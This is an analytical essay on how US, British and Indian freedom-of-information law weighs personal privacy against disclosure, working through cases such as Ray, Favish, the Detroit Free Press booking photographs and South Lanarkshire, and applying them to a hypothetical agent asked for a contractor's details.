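The appeals court ordered the State Department to hand over the names. It accepted that the names alone would reveal nothing about the government, but thought that new interviews could show whether American officials were monitoring Haiti properly and reporting honestly. Lawyers call this "derivative use" because the public benefit comes from what someone does with the information after its release. At the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer argued that private names "reveal nothing about how Government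 conducts its business".

The Supreme Court reversed, in another opinion by Stevens. The returnees had spoken under a promise of confidentiality, and exposure could embarrass them or lead to retaliation. The edited reports already showed the public how many people the department had interviewed, when, and what they said. Nothing suggested that a second round of interviews would add to this, and "mere speculation about hypothetical public benefits" could not outweigh a significant invasion of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Upholds Privacy in Ray* (1992) concedes that the Court did not say derivative benefits can never count.

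In *Reclaiming the Right to Know*, Frey (2021) finds a double standard here. Retaliation was speculative too, and would also have required someone to act on the names after release. Stevens admitted that the danger was impossible to measure, yet gave it great weight. He even counted Ray's plan to contact the returnees as a reason to protect their names, although a requester's intended use is supposed to be irrelevant and did not count in Ray's favor.

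Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Kennedy, would have excluded the effects of later uses from both sides of the balance. He noted that Exemption 6 covers disclosures that would "constitute" an invasion of privacy, not those that would lead to one. In 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington also treated the two sides alike, but it held that a court that considers later harms must consider later benefits too. The federal appeals court in New York remains doubtful about counting later benefits, according to the Department of Justice.

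Counting both seems right, since the main danger in releasing a name or an address is nearly always what someone does with it next. The facts of a case can still justify treating the two differently. In a 2009 case about the names of eyewitnesses and FBI agents, the Ninth Circuit observed that the names would be useful only if somebody contacted these people, which would intrude on them further. But Stevens was too quick to assume that Ray would learn nothing new, because people who had fled a dictatorship might well have told a refugee lawyer things they had not told an embassy official.

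Ray later won a similar case. *INS must release names of deported Haitians* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1994) reports that a federal judge in Miami ordered the immigration service in 1994 to give him the names and addresses of other returnees. The United States had already given their details to the Haitian authorities, which weakened the argument about retaliation. Nobody had interviewed these returnees, so the public had no summaries to rely on. Ray succeeded with the same plan as before because disclosure would do less harm and the public had no other way to learn what it wanted to know.

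An agent would face this question if the homeowner asked for the names and phone numbers of the contractor's past customers. The homeowner might learn about his work by calling them, but not from the list alone. Sharing the list would also expose several more people outside the conversation. As with Ray's first request, a less intrusive source may be enough. The agent could suggest asking the contractor for references, so he can first check that those customers are happy to take a call.

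### Is the threshold circular?

The obvious complaint about the *Favish* threshold is that requesters often need the records to get the evidence the test requires. If officials have hidden their misconduct well, the proof will be in the files they are withholding. Frey makes a similar complaint, that *Ray* presumed official reports to be sound without saying what evidence would overcome the presumption.

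Frey gives an example of a similar demand. In August 2020 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked the U.S. Postal Service for records of financial interests that its new head, Louis DeJoy, had to give up. The Postal Service refused, partly because the group had not explained how the records would add to public understanding of the agency's work. The group could hardly have explained this in detail without knowing what the records contained.

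Evidence of misconduct usually turns up in more than one place. Within a week of that refusal, witnesses told a congressional subcommittee that DeJoy held investments worth tens of millions of dollars in Postal Service contractors. Requesters can also use court findings, whistleblowers, or the parts of a file that an agency has already released. In one case that the Department of Justice cites, a death-row inmate showed that a reasonable person could believe the FBI was withholding information that supported his claim of innocence. A judge can also read disputed records in private. If suspicion were enough, anyone could get a private file by accusing the agency that held it, risking nothing themselves, while the person in the file would lose some privacy.

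This reply works well for Favish, who had the findings of five inquiries against him and no evidence of his own, but less well for Ray. Almost all the information about the treatment of the returnees came from the department whose honesty he was questioning, and the names were his best means of checking it. The threshold is easiest to defend when someone independent has already investigated. When nobody has, a court could reasonably accept weaker evidence, especially if the likely harm to the people named is small.

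### What an agent could accept as evidence

An agent can apply part of Kennedy's test without evidence, by checking whether the requested fact would help with the stated purpose. A home address doesn't help a homeowner decide whether a contractor does good work, so that reason doesn't justify disclosing the address, even if the reason is true. A dishonest user can invent a purpose that fits the request better, but even then the agent need only disclose what that purpose requires.

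Suppose the homeowner now says, without offering evidence, that the contractor has vanished with the deposit. In a 2011 case against the FBI, the requester's only support was his own affidavit listing suspicious circumstances, and the appeals court in Washington found that insufficient. A message to an agent is weaker evidence than an affidavit because the user isn't under oath. Uploading the contract and a bank record of the payment would make the homeowner's story more detailed and somewhat more credible, but the agent usually can't tell whether a document is genuine, and convincing forgeries are now easy to make.

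Evidence from someone with no stake in the request is better. In 2010 the same court ordered the release of the names of unsuccessful applicants for clemency, relying on an inspector general's report about whether improper considerations had influenced pardon decisions. For the homeowner, the closest equivalent would be a court judgment against the contractor or a disciplinary finding by his licensing board. An agent can look for these itself before it searches for anything more private.

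In *Favish*, the requester accused investigators, but the privacy at stake belonged to Foster's family. Here, the homeowner is accusing the person whose address is in question. If the accusation is false, disclosing the address would harm the contractor a second time, and he has no chance to respond. An agent therefore has more reason to presume that he behaved properly than a court has to presume the same of a government department, which has lawyers to defend it.

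That presumption hurts the first victim of a dishonest contractor, who will find no judgments or complaints because nobody has sued or complained yet. An agent that insisted on independent evidence would refuse to give the address to a person with every right to sue. It could still help by drafting a complaint to the licensing board, finding the business address on the license, or explaining how to start a small claims case. American courts do something similar when they tell FOIA requesters who want records for a private lawsuit to seek them in that lawsuit, where a judge can hear from both sides and limit who sees which records.

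## How American courts have struck the balance since

In its 1989 and 2004 decisions, the Supreme Court told judges what to weigh, but mostly not how heavily to weigh it. Anyone borrowing from the case law therefore needs to know how later cases were decided, and whether a lawyer who knew the facts could have predicted the results.

### How often privacy prevails

Agencies cite the two privacy exemptions more often than all the others combined. Exemption 6 made up 36 percent of the exemptions cited in fiscal year 2025 and Exemption 7(C) another 25 percent, while the national security exemption made up about 0.2 percent, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The pattern goes back at least to 2003, when the Center for Effective Government's *Government Increasingly Citing Privacy for FOIA Denials* described a study of 13 Cabinet departments in which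 almost two out of three denials over five years cited privacy.

Most of these decisions are probably routine. Agencies decided 824,767 requests on their merits in fiscal year 2025. They released everything in 19 percent, part of the record in 75 percent and nothing in 6 percent. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, so a typical privacy redaction may well be a name blacked out in an immigration file. Few of these decisions reach a judge. Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal Freedom of Information Act Litigation Over a Decade* (2025) counts roughly 7,000 lawsuits in ten years, while agencies received 1.7 million requests in 2025 alone.

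Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often courts uphold withholding under the privacy exemptions alone. The Department of Justice's *List of Freedom of Information Act Decisions Rendered in 2022* (2023) gives each case's outcome and the exemptions involved, but one outcome often covers several exemptions. For example, when the news organization 100Reporters sued the State Department, the judge granted part of the government's motion. The entry lists both privacy exemptions and three others, but doesn't show which of them succeeded.

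The closest figure comes from 48 cases decided in 2020, in which requesters challenged the Justice Department's use of exemptions. District judges ruled on 131 exemption claims, and in 85 percent of them they let the department keep everything it had withheld. Only about 24 claims involved Exemption 6, and the count for law enforcement records doesn't separate privacy from other grounds. The department's estimated chance of a complete win rose from 77 percent before the most liberal judge in the sample to 87 percent before a moderate one.

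These rates are high for a law that requires judges to review each refusal afresh. Kwoka (2013), in *Deferring to Secrecy*, notes that courts uphold agencies' FOIA decisions substantially more often than agency decisions they are supposed to defer to. She blames judges' willingness to accept the government's statements of fact, and pro-government procedures unique to FOIA cases. Perlin (2020) found that in national security cases courts upheld the government's claims 76.2 percent of the time even when its written justification was substandard, and that better justifications made no statistically significant difference.

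Part of the government's success may come from choosing its cases, since an agency with a weak argument can release the records before a judge rules. Still, when a FOIA case does reach a ruling, the agency is likely to win.

### Booking photographs and criminal dockets

In 1996 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, ordered the release of booking photographs of defendants in ongoing federal prosecutions. The judges saw no privacy interest because the defendants had already been publicly named and had appeared in open court. The U.S. Marshals Service complied in those four states and refused requests from elsewhere. Requesters outside the region got around this by having someone inside it file the request, which is how the photograph of the fraudster Bernie Madoff was released.

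Appeals courts in Atlanta and Denver rejected the 1996 reasoning in 2011 and 2012, and the marshals then stopped releasing the photographs anywhere. When the *Detroit Free Press* asked for pictures of four Michigan police officers charged with bribery and drug conspiracy, the full Sixth Circuit reheard the question. *Detroit Free Press v. Dep't of Justice* (2016) overruled the 1996 decision by nine votes to seven.

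Judge Deborah Cook wrote for the majority that a booking photograph captures people at a humiliating moment and suggests guilt so strongly that courts discourage showing one to a jury. In 1996, a booking photograph would appear in the news and then effectively disappear. By 2016, websites were republishing photographs from decades-old arrests, and people were paying to have them taken down.

Judge Danny Boggs replied in dissent that arrests have always been public and that police displayed "rogues' galleries" of suspects in the nineteenth century. Unlike a rap sheet, a photograph doesn't compile anything that is hard to find. He pointed out that an idle search can also turn up old court filings, which the majority surely didn't consider private. He added that bruises in a booking photograph can reveal a beating. Cook answered that an arrestee who wants the picture released can waive his privacy.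 But few arrestees would know that anyone had requested it, and one photograph cannot reveal a pattern in whom the government prosecutes.

Cook seems right about the privacy interest, since the photograph adds a good deal of shame to a public charge and usually little information. Her answer about abuse is weaker, for the reasons Boggs gives. The majority still allowed for the release of some photographs by telling the lower court to weigh the interests case by case, which Boggs thought would take too long to be useful to a newspaper.

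Two rulings on phone tracking show how a conviction affects the balance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to know how prosecutors had used cell phone location data obtained without a warrant, and asked for the names and docket numbers of the resulting criminal cases. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the government to release this information for cases that had ended in a conviction or a public guilty plea. The court found that these defendants had only a slight privacy interest, while the public had a strong interest in learning about a disputed form of surveillance. In 2014 the same court let the government withhold the details of defendants who had been acquitted or had their cases dismissed. It reasoned that when the government accuses people and fails to prove its case, it has a special duty to protect them from further exposure. The ACLU also had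 less need for these details because it could already study the cases that ended in convictions.

If the homeowner's agent followed this distinction, it might report the contractor's recent theft conviction but leave out a charge that prosecutors dropped. But a conviction alone would not justify disclosure. Convictions mattered in 2011 because the dockets would show how the government used its powers, whereas Charles Medico's rap sheet would have stayed private in 1989 even if it had listed many convictions.

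The courts treated search engines differently in the photograph and docket cases. In 2011 the court in Washington thought disclosure would do little harm because it would create just "one more place" where a search could find the conviction. The Sixth Circuit thought the ease of searching made a photograph very damaging. The two views are compatible if the question is whether disclosure adds anything to what a search already finds. The convictions were already in public court records, while the marshals' photographs would be newly available. An agent that repeats the first result for the contractor's name likewise adds less than one that finds a forgotten picture.

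### Names and addresses that show what an agency did

After four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave aid to households across the state. Some of the money went to Miami-Dade County for a storm that came ashore about a hundred miles to the north. Several newspapers suspected waste and asked for the recipients' names and addresses. In *News-Press* (2007), the appeals court in Atlanta ordered FEMA to release the addresses but let it withhold the names.

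The federal employees' unions got the opposite result in 1994, when they received names but not home addresses. The Florida addresses, however, could show what an agency had done. A reporter could compare them with the path of the storm, or go and look at the roofs, and judge whether FEMA had paid for real damage.

Withholding the names gave the Florida households fairly weak protection, because property records would often reveal those names. But it did stop a curious neighbor from searching the list for a particular person.

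A harder case concerned a U.S. Army school for Latin American soldiers and police. In 1989 Salvadoran soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter, and 19 of the 26 soldiers implicated had attended the school. In 1994 the Defense Department began releasing the names of students and instructors going back to 1946. Activists built a database of about 60,000 people and used it to identify graduates accused of abuses. Congress later barred training for foreign units credibly linked to gross human rights violations, and replaced the school with an institute that had to teach human rights. The Defense Department stopped releasing names in 2005.

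Two of the activists asked for the names from 2005 to 2010. In *Theresa Cameranesi, et al v. DOD, et al* (2017), the Ninth Circuit sided with the government by two votes to one. Judge Sandra Ikuta accepted that drug traffickers, terrorists or hostile governments might attack people they could connect with the American military. The evidence included a general's account of a Mexican naval officer who had never attended the institute. The officer died in a raid on a drug cartel, and after his name became public, his mother, wife and children were murdered. Ikuta thought the names would add little to the public reports by the institute's civilian board on its teaching and its vetting of students. She also found that a graduate's later conduct was a poor guide to what the institute was doing.

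In dissent, Judge Paul Watford called the board's reports "utterly useless" for checking the government's work, because they gave conclusions without the underlying facts. Nothing in the court record showed that anyone had harassed or attacked any of the 60,000 people already named because of their training. The department had released names for a decade and had not explained, with evidence, why the danger was greater in 2005. Ikuta replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to justify a change of policy, only to show that disclosure would now be clearly unwarranted.

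Watford has the better argument about the reports, since the activists wanted to test the vetting the board had praised. His point about the absence of attacks is less conclusive, because investigators might never connect the murder of an officer in Colombia with a list published in the United States. But ten years of disclosure seems more informative than a story about someone who was never on the list.

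Ikuta and Watford also disagreed about the evidence of official mistakes. The activists cited two accused human rights abusers whom the institute had admitted. These examples did not persuade Ikuta, but Watford thought the old school's record was enough evidence. In 2014 the appeals court in Boston had ordered the release of the names of immigrants whom federal officers arrested in 2011. The newspaper in that case could show that the immigrants had earlier convictions or deportation orders and had still stayed in the country for years. Its evidence concerned the people it wanted to identify, so it did not have to argue from a few known mistakes to a much larger group.

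### Senior officials and front-line staff

In *CREW v. DOJ* (2014), Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked for the FBI's records on Tom DeLay, a former Republican House majority leader. The FBI had investigated him in connection with a lobbying scandal, and in 2010 he announced that the Justice Department would not charge him. The department refused to release any of the records and did not examine them one by one before refusing.

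The appeals court in Washington rejected the blanket refusal. DeLay had announced the investigation himself, so he had little interest left in hiding its existence, but he still had an interest in keeping its details private. The public had a weighty interest in how the FBI and prosecutors had dealt with a powerful politician. The group alleged no misconduct by these officials, so it didn't need the kind of evidence that Allan Favish had lacked. The court ordered the department to justify its withholding in more detail, but not to release the file.

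Junior employees usually get more protection. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service withhold the names of 23 employees who had fought a wildfire in which two firefighters died. The requester wanted to question the employees about the official account. The court feared unwanted contact from reporters, curious neighbors and the requester itself, and thought that new interviews would add little to the earlier investigations.

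An official's rank affects both sides of the balance. A senior official has accepted more scrutiny and is more likely to have made a decision that explains what the agency did. A contractor hired by a homeowner has no comparable public role, so an agent can't justify searching his past by treating him like someone who sought office.

### The foreseeable-harm requirement

Congress made withholding harder in 2016. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or if another law forbids disclosure. The agency must also consider whether it can release part of a record. The change applies only to requests made after it became law, so it did not cover the activists' 2011 request for the trainees' names.

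Most of the litigation over this requirement concerns Exemption 5, which covers agencies' internal deliberations. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), for example, four people whom the government had refused asylum wanted the assessments that asylum officers had written about them. The agency released the factual parts but withheld the officers' analysis, and an official explained in a sworn statement why releasing the analysis would do harm. The appeals court in Washington found the explanation sufficient.

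The requirement is harder to apply to privacy. Once an agency has shown that a disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, it has more or less shown harm to the interest the exemption protects, and trial judges have often asked for little more. The requirement could matter more when no public interest favors disclosure, because under the 1989 procedure even a modest privacy interest is then enough to justify withholding. A judge who took the 2016 wording seriously might first ask whether disclosure would leave anyone worse off.

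So far it seems to matter mainly when an agency poorly explains why it withheld information. FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks these cases, reported two contrasting rulings in December 2023. The appeals court in Washington let the Transportation Security Administration withhold the names of certain agents connected with a passenger's screening. In a suit by the National Press Club, a trial judge found that the immigration enforcement agency had not adequately justified its privacy redactions.

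In January 2025 the same appeals court ruled against the U.S. Park Police, the force that had photographed Vincent Foster's body. The Human Rights Defense Center, which campaigns for prisoners' rights, had asked for records of settled claims against the force. The police blacked out officers' names, but the court found their explanation too general to justify this under Exemption 6. The police had also left some names visible by mistake, and the trial judge had barred the group from using them. The appeals court held that the judge had no power to do this. An agency that discloses a name by accident may be unable to stop the recipient from using it.

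The Park Police and the Transportation Security Administration were both protecting front-line staff, and both were before the same court. The quality of their explanations probably accounts for some of the difference in outcome, a larger effect than Perlin found in national security cases. But a few rulings can't show how often the quality of an explanation matters.

Courts rarely weigh privacy in routine FOIA cases. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* lists ten decisions dated October 5 to 23, 2026. Only one summary mentions a privacy exemption, and the judge dismissed that case as moot. Most of the others concerned procedure, such as delays, pleadings and legal fees.

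### Which facts decide cases

The table gives the outcome of the main cases and the facts that seem to have mattered most.

| What the requester wanted | Court and year | Outcome | Facts that seem to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking photographs of defendants who had appeared in court | Sixth Circuit, 1996 | Release | Names and charges already public |
| Booking photographs of four police officers | Sixth Circuit, 2016 | 1996 rule overturned, each case to be weighed | Lasting humiliation online |
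| Recipients of disaster aid | Atlanta, 2007 | Addresses released, names withheld | Addresses were enough to check the payments |
| Dockets of convicted defendants | Washington, 2011 | Release | Convictions, and a disputed surveillance method |
| Dockets of defendants without convictions | Washington, 2014 | Withheld | Acquittal or dismissal |
| FBI records on Tom DeLay | Washington, 2014 | Blanket refusal rejected | High office, and his own announcement |
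| Names of arrested immigrants | Boston, 2014 | Release | Evidence of official failure in their own cases |
| Names of foreign military trainees | Ninth Circuit, 2017 | Withheld | Risk of violence, and existing public reports |
| Names of police officers in settled claims | Washington, 2025 | Withholding not justified | Vague explanation by the agency |

The best predictor of whether a court will order release is whether the fact would help the public check an agency's work. If it would not, the requester nearly always loses, however ordinary the information is. If it would, courts are more likely to order release when the person was convicted or holds high office, and less likely when the person was acquitted or holds a junior post. These effects are fairly consistent, but there are too few cases to quantify them.

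Judges also readily choose partial release when it would give the requester most of what they need, as with the Florida addresses. In 2023 the appeals court in New York went further in a case the ACLU brought over immigration records. The government had withheld the identification numbers that link one person's records across its databases, and the court told it to replace them with codes that had no other meaning. The ACLU could then follow each person from arrest to deportation without learning their identity. An agent could do something similar for a user who wants to study many people, but this wouldn't help the homeowner, who is asking about one named man.

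The risk of harassment is less useful for predicting outcomes, because it appears in so many cases and courts set a low bar for it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites the older standard that a threat to privacy must be "more palpable than mere possibilities", but the Ninth Circuit accepts a "potential for harassment" and has counted even unwanted sales calls and mail. Such a risk is enough for a court to consider the subject's interest, but it does little to show how much weight that interest will get. Buyers of property seized by federal agents have received almost no protection, because they had freely entered a lawful sale and had little to fear from exposure.

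Prior publicity is even less reliable. It counted heavily against DeLay and the convicted defendants, but not against the people in the booking photographs, whose names and charges were just as public. The military trainees kept their privacy even though the government had published the names of earlier trainees for ten years. Judges seem to care whether the particular disclosure would do new harm, which is hard to tell from the fact that something was once public.

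The judges in the photograph and trainee cases read the same records and applied the same legal test but split nine to seven and two to one. A model that agreed with Boggs or Watford would not have misunderstood the law. A developer who tests a model on FOIA cases should therefore score close cases differently from the phone-tracking pair, perhaps by accepting either outcome if the model identifies the interests on both sides.

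## The British legitimate interests test and India's change to a flat exemption

American judges gave no weight to a requester's private reasons, however good. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets officials consider such reasons, because it applies data protection law to requests for personal data, and the requester's purpose matters under that law. India's Right to Information Act also required officials to weigh privacy against other interests, until an amendment in November 2025 exempted personal information as a class.

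### Section 40 and the public interest test

Section 40 of the British Act covers requests for personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. Data about someone other than the requester are exempt if any one of three conditions applies. The National Audit Office's *FOI 1809* (2025) quotes the first and most important condition, which is that disclosure "to a member of the public otherwise than under this Act" would break the data protection principles. An official must therefore decide whether data protection law would allow the disclosure if the Act gave the requester no right to the data.

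This removes the Act's usual preference for openness. The UK Supreme Court's *South Lanarkshire Council v The Scottish Information Commissioner* (2013) quotes Lord Hope's earlier ruling that there is "no presumption in favour of the release of personal data" under the equivalent Scottish Act. American courts start with a presumption in favour of release.

Data protection law requires a lawful basis for any disclosure. The ICO's *Part three*, the regulator's current guidance on the first condition, discourages officials from relying on the subject's consent, which is often hard to get and which the subject can withdraw. That usually leaves the legitimate interests test. Officials take its three questions in order and refuse the request at the first failure:

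1. Is the requester, or the holder, pursuing a legitimate interest?
2. Is disclosure necessary for that interest?
3. Does the interest outweigh the subject's interests and rights?

The Act also has a general public interest test, in section 2, which is easy to confuse with the third question. According to the ICO's *The public interest test*, it applies to "qualified" exemptions, where the holder may withhold information only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The public interest here means the public good, and a requester's private interests generally don't count. Section 40's first condition is an "absolute" exemption, so the section 2 test doesn't apply to a request that fails the legitimate interests test.

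The two tests also treat a tie differently. Under section 2, a tie leads to disclosure, but the ICO tells officials to withhold personal data unless the interest in disclosure outweighs the subject's interests. The guidance seems stricter than the law it explains, which allows disclosure "except where such interests are overridden" by the subject's interests.

### Which interests count

The ICO accepts private interests as well as public ones. Its examples include someone who needs information to support a complaint, and a residents' association that wants to challenge a decision. Requesters don't have to give a reason and officials don't have to ask for one, but an official who knows the reason should take it into account. A British requester with an honest private purpose is therefore better off mentioning it.

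Most serious purposes count as legitimate interests. One tribunal accepted the interest of a man who was worried about the safety of barn conversions and wanted building control files to check whether the local authority was enforcing its regulations. Another tribunal rejected a request for the name of the person who approved an inaccurate press release. The error was minor, officials had already corrected it, and the requester had said he hoped "to catch a senior civil servant, or better still a politician".

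He might have done better by saying he wanted to know who was accountable for the mistake. Officials rarely investigate a stated purpose, so this first step mainly catches people who admit to a poor one. An agent would have the same problem with its users, so it would have to rely mostly on the other two steps.

### What "necessary" means

In May 2010 Mark Irvine, an equal pay campaigner, asked South Lanarkshire Council in Scotland how many of its employees in one manual job were at each of ten points on its pay scale. He wanted to know whether the council favored work that men had traditionally done. He did not ask for names. The council called the requests vexatious, then said instead that the figures were personal data. The Scottish Information Commissioner ordered their release, and the council appealed as far as the UK Supreme Court, which unanimously ruled against the council in July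 2013.

The council argued that "necessary" had a stricter meaning than the Commissioner had given it. Lady Hale, writing for the court, held that it means "reasonably" necessary, not absolutely or strictly necessary. But a disclosure isn't necessary if the requester could achieve the same aim with something less intrusive. Irvine's request met this test easily, because nobody could identify an employee from the figures and he couldn't have compared pay without them. If he had asked for names and addresses, the Commissioner would have had to consider whether less intrusive information would have served his purpose.

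Hale also said that a legitimate interest may be purely private. Irvine worked with an organization that was pursuing equal pay claims for more than 2,000 of the council's employees, but the Commissioner had also found a wider public interest in fair pay. The case therefore doesn't show whether a private interest alone would have been enough.

In a case from the ICO guidance, a tribunal refused a more intrusive request at the necessity step. Someone had asked the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, whether it had investigated complaints against a named doctor. The tribunal agreed that patients have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a doctor is fit to practice. But most complaints come to nothing, and the regulator already publishes the decisions and sanctions that follow from serious ones. Patients would learn more about a doctor's fitness from those than from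 knowing that a complaint was made.

By the same reasoning, an agent that found a licensing board's ruling on the contractor might never need to search for an arrest.

### Likely harm and reasonable expectations

If disclosure is necessary, officials then apply the balancing test. The ICO tells them to consider the harm or distress disclosure could cause, whether the information is already public or known to some people, any objection from the subject, and what privacy the subject could reasonably expect. They should have evidence connecting the disclosure to the harm, and they give extra weight to the interests of children and vulnerable adults. They don't have to consult the subject, and can't extend the deadline to do so.

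Under this test, information that was once public can stop counting as public. The General Medical Council used to make a doctor's removal from its register available for ten years. When someone requested the decision about one doctor after that period, an appeal tribunal held in 2021 that its earlier publication was "simply not relevant". The question is whether an ordinary member of the public could realistically find the information now. This is clearer than the American treatment of prior publicity, though agents will make it realistic for people to find many more old facts.

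Expectations of privacy depend partly on a person's role. Senior officials who spend public money must expect more scrutiny than junior staff, especially of their work. Those deciding a request also consider any promise of confidentiality the holder made, which creates a risk that a holder could promise confidentiality and later cite its own promise as the reason to refuse.

The House of Commons tried something like this when three journalists asked for details of the housing allowance that members of Parliament from outside inner London could claim. The House published only each member's yearly total, but the journalists wanted the claim forms and receipts of 14 members, including Tony Blair. The Information Commissioner ordered a breakdown into 12 categories of spending. A tribunal then ordered almost full disclosure.

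The House appealed, arguing that members reasonably expected to disclose nothing more than the totals because the Speaker had told them in 2002 that publishing these would satisfy the Act. The High Court rejected this argument in *Corporate Officer of the House of Commons v The Information Commissioner* (2008). It said that members could not reasonably expect an exemption from a law that Parliament had passed and applied to itself, and that none of the 14 had claimed to rely on the Speaker's letter. The tribunal had also found that the allowance's rules were unclear and its checks very limited. The court said that once this emerged, members could hardly expect their individual claims to stay private.

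On this view, a reasonable expectation is what the subject is entitled to expect, which may differ from what the subject did expect. The contractor might sincerely expect that no customer will see a court judgment against him for shoddy work, but that wouldn't make the expectation reasonable.

### Members' home addresses

The tribunal's order covered the addresses of the homes for which members had claimed. A member could keep an address confidential only for a special security reason, such as a stalker or a terrorist threat. The House objected that a home address is central to privacy, and that searching land records for one is much harder than getting it on request. It added that a threat might arise after publication, when it would be too late to remove the address.

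The High Court was not persuaded. The House had raised the general objection only on appeal, and had offered no evidence of a threat to any of the 14. The judges said a home address "may not be very private at all", because candidates, voters and company directors have to register one, and a determined searcher can usually find it. The American Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about scattered public records in 1989.

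But the judges also said that disclosing an address needs a justification, and they found a strong one. Some evidence suggested that a member had claimed for a property that did not exist. Nobody could check that without the address, just as reporters in Florida needed addresses to check where disaster aid had gone. The judges accepted that better controls on the allowance might change their conclusion.

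The House had the better argument about later threats, because an exception for known dangers can't help someone whose stalker appears next year. A judge at least hears about existing dangers from the holder's lawyers, while an agent asked for the contractor's address will probably not know that he has a violent relative.

Parliament soon changed the law. Six days after the ruling, the government announced that there would be no further appeal, according to Julian Lewis' *Business Question* (2008), a transcript on an MP's website. The *Freedom of Information (Parliament and National Assembly for Wales) Order 2008* then removed information about any member's residential address from the Act's scope. The Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments' *Twenty-Seventh Report* attributes the change to members' concern for their own and their families' security. Press Gazette reported that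 the change covered all of a member's homes, including any for which the member had claimed public money.

A decision by the ICO (2009) shows the effect. The Order came into force while the Commissioner was investigating a complaint about one member's expenses, and it removed the member's address from the case. Nobody had to consider whether that member faced any danger or whether the claim was in any doubt.

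### A private but honest request in both countries

Suppose the contractor has disappeared with the deposit. The homeowner wants to sue him and asks a public authority for his home address, which it has on file. An official following the 1989 American procedure would refuse without considering the lost money.

A British official would consider the homeowner's request. It passes the first step because recovering a deposit is a legitimate interest. At the second step, the official would look for a less intrusive way to deliver the court papers, such as sending them to a business address. If there were none, the official would weigh the homeowner's loss against the harm to the contractor and his family.

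The homeowner might still lose, because the ICO tells officials to treat any release under the Act as a release to the world, even if the requester intends to keep the information private. The official must therefore justify giving everyone the address to help one person sue. If the contractor printed his home address on every estimate, the homeowner would probably get it, since disclosure would do little new harm.

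A request to know whether the contractor had been arrested would be less likely to succeed. The British rules on criminal offence data cover allegations as well as convictions, and require an extra condition before disclosure. In practice, the subject must have consented or clearly made the information public. In 2023 a tribunal applied these rules to an elected politician, holding that a council could not lawfully tell a journalist whether it held information about a named councillor's alleged illegal dumping of waste. For criminal records, then, the British rule is nearly as flat as the American one.

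For most other requests, the British test is a better model for an agent than FOIA's. It allows for the ordinary private reasons people have for asking about each other, and it directs the holder to the least intrusive answer. The test also covers what an agent does before it answers. Lady Hale pointed out in the UK Supreme Court ruling that it applies to every kind of processing, including collecting, consulting and combining data.

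### India removes the balance from its privacy clause

Section 8(1)(j) of India's Right to Information Act of 2005 covers personal information. Business Standard's *RTI vs privacy* (2026) explains that officials could originally withhold such information if it had no connection with public activity or interest, or if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they could release it when the larger public interest justified doing so.

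The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 replaced this with an exemption for personal information, dropping both limits and the public interest proviso. The change took effect on November 13, 2025. The government says that privacy deserves meaningful protection and that the amended law still balances it against the right to information. The best support for this position is section 8(2), which the amendment did not change and which still permits disclosure of exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm to the protected interests.

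Critics worry about records in which personal details are the evidence of official wrongdoing. Business Standard gives the example of a reporter checking whether an official's relatives have undisclosed interests in a company that receives public contracts. Others might want to know whether an appointee has the right qualifications, or whether welfare payments reached the people entitled to them. If officials read the new exemption broadly, all of this becomes harder to find out.

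Under section 8(2), an official can still release the relatives' interests if the public interest is strong enough, so calling the amendment a total ban goes too far. But the loss of the clause's public interest proviso probably mattered less than the loss of its limits on what officials could withhold. An appointee's qualifications plainly have a connection with public activity, so under the old wording an official who wanted to withhold them had to show that disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Now they are exempt simply because they are personal, and are released only if an official decides that the override applies.

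The Supreme Court of India is considering several challenges. Roy reports on a hearing on August 7, 2026, before Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana, in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*. Bagchi said the question was whether the law could impose a "blanket prohibition" or had to take a "proportionate approach". He also said that the Right to Information Act covers every kind of record while the data protection law concerns digital ones, and asked whether the state had a reasonable basis for treating digital information more cautiously.

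The Digital News Publishers Association has since joined the challenge. Its petition came from 21 publishers, according to The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026). On October 27 the court asked the government to respond to the petition, including a request to suspend the disputed provisions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the court listed the petition for November 17 with the earlier ones.

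The publishers' main complaint is instead that the data protection law has no exemption for journalism. Roy and Chatterjee (2026) report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the publishers' lawyer told the court this amounts to censorship before publication. The publishers could win on that point while the amended clause stays as it is. That would help reporters who already have a document, but not a citizen requesting one.

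### When a flat rule is worth its cost

Balancing is slow and expensive. Irvine waited more than three years for ten numbers that identified nobody, and The Herald's *South Lanarkshire Council loses pay scale disclosure challenge* calls the dispute a £100,000 legal battle. A flat rule avoids that expense and also protects people from dangers the data holder doesn't know about.

A rule can also save time by favoring the use of data. *Recognised Legitimate Interest*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, describes a 2025 British law that lets organizations use personal data for certain approved purposes without weighing the subject's interests each time, because legislators did that weighing in advance.

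The harm a flat rule does depends mostly on how much it covers. Britain's 2008 Order covers a few kinds of information about a small group of people, and a requester can still ask what those people spent, while India's exemption covers personal information of every kind. Most government files mention somebody, so officials who want to hide a mistake will often find personal information in the record of it.

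An override like section 8(2) reduces this harm only if officials use it. A cautious official may find it safer not to look for a reason to release a record, particularly if refusing carries no penalty.

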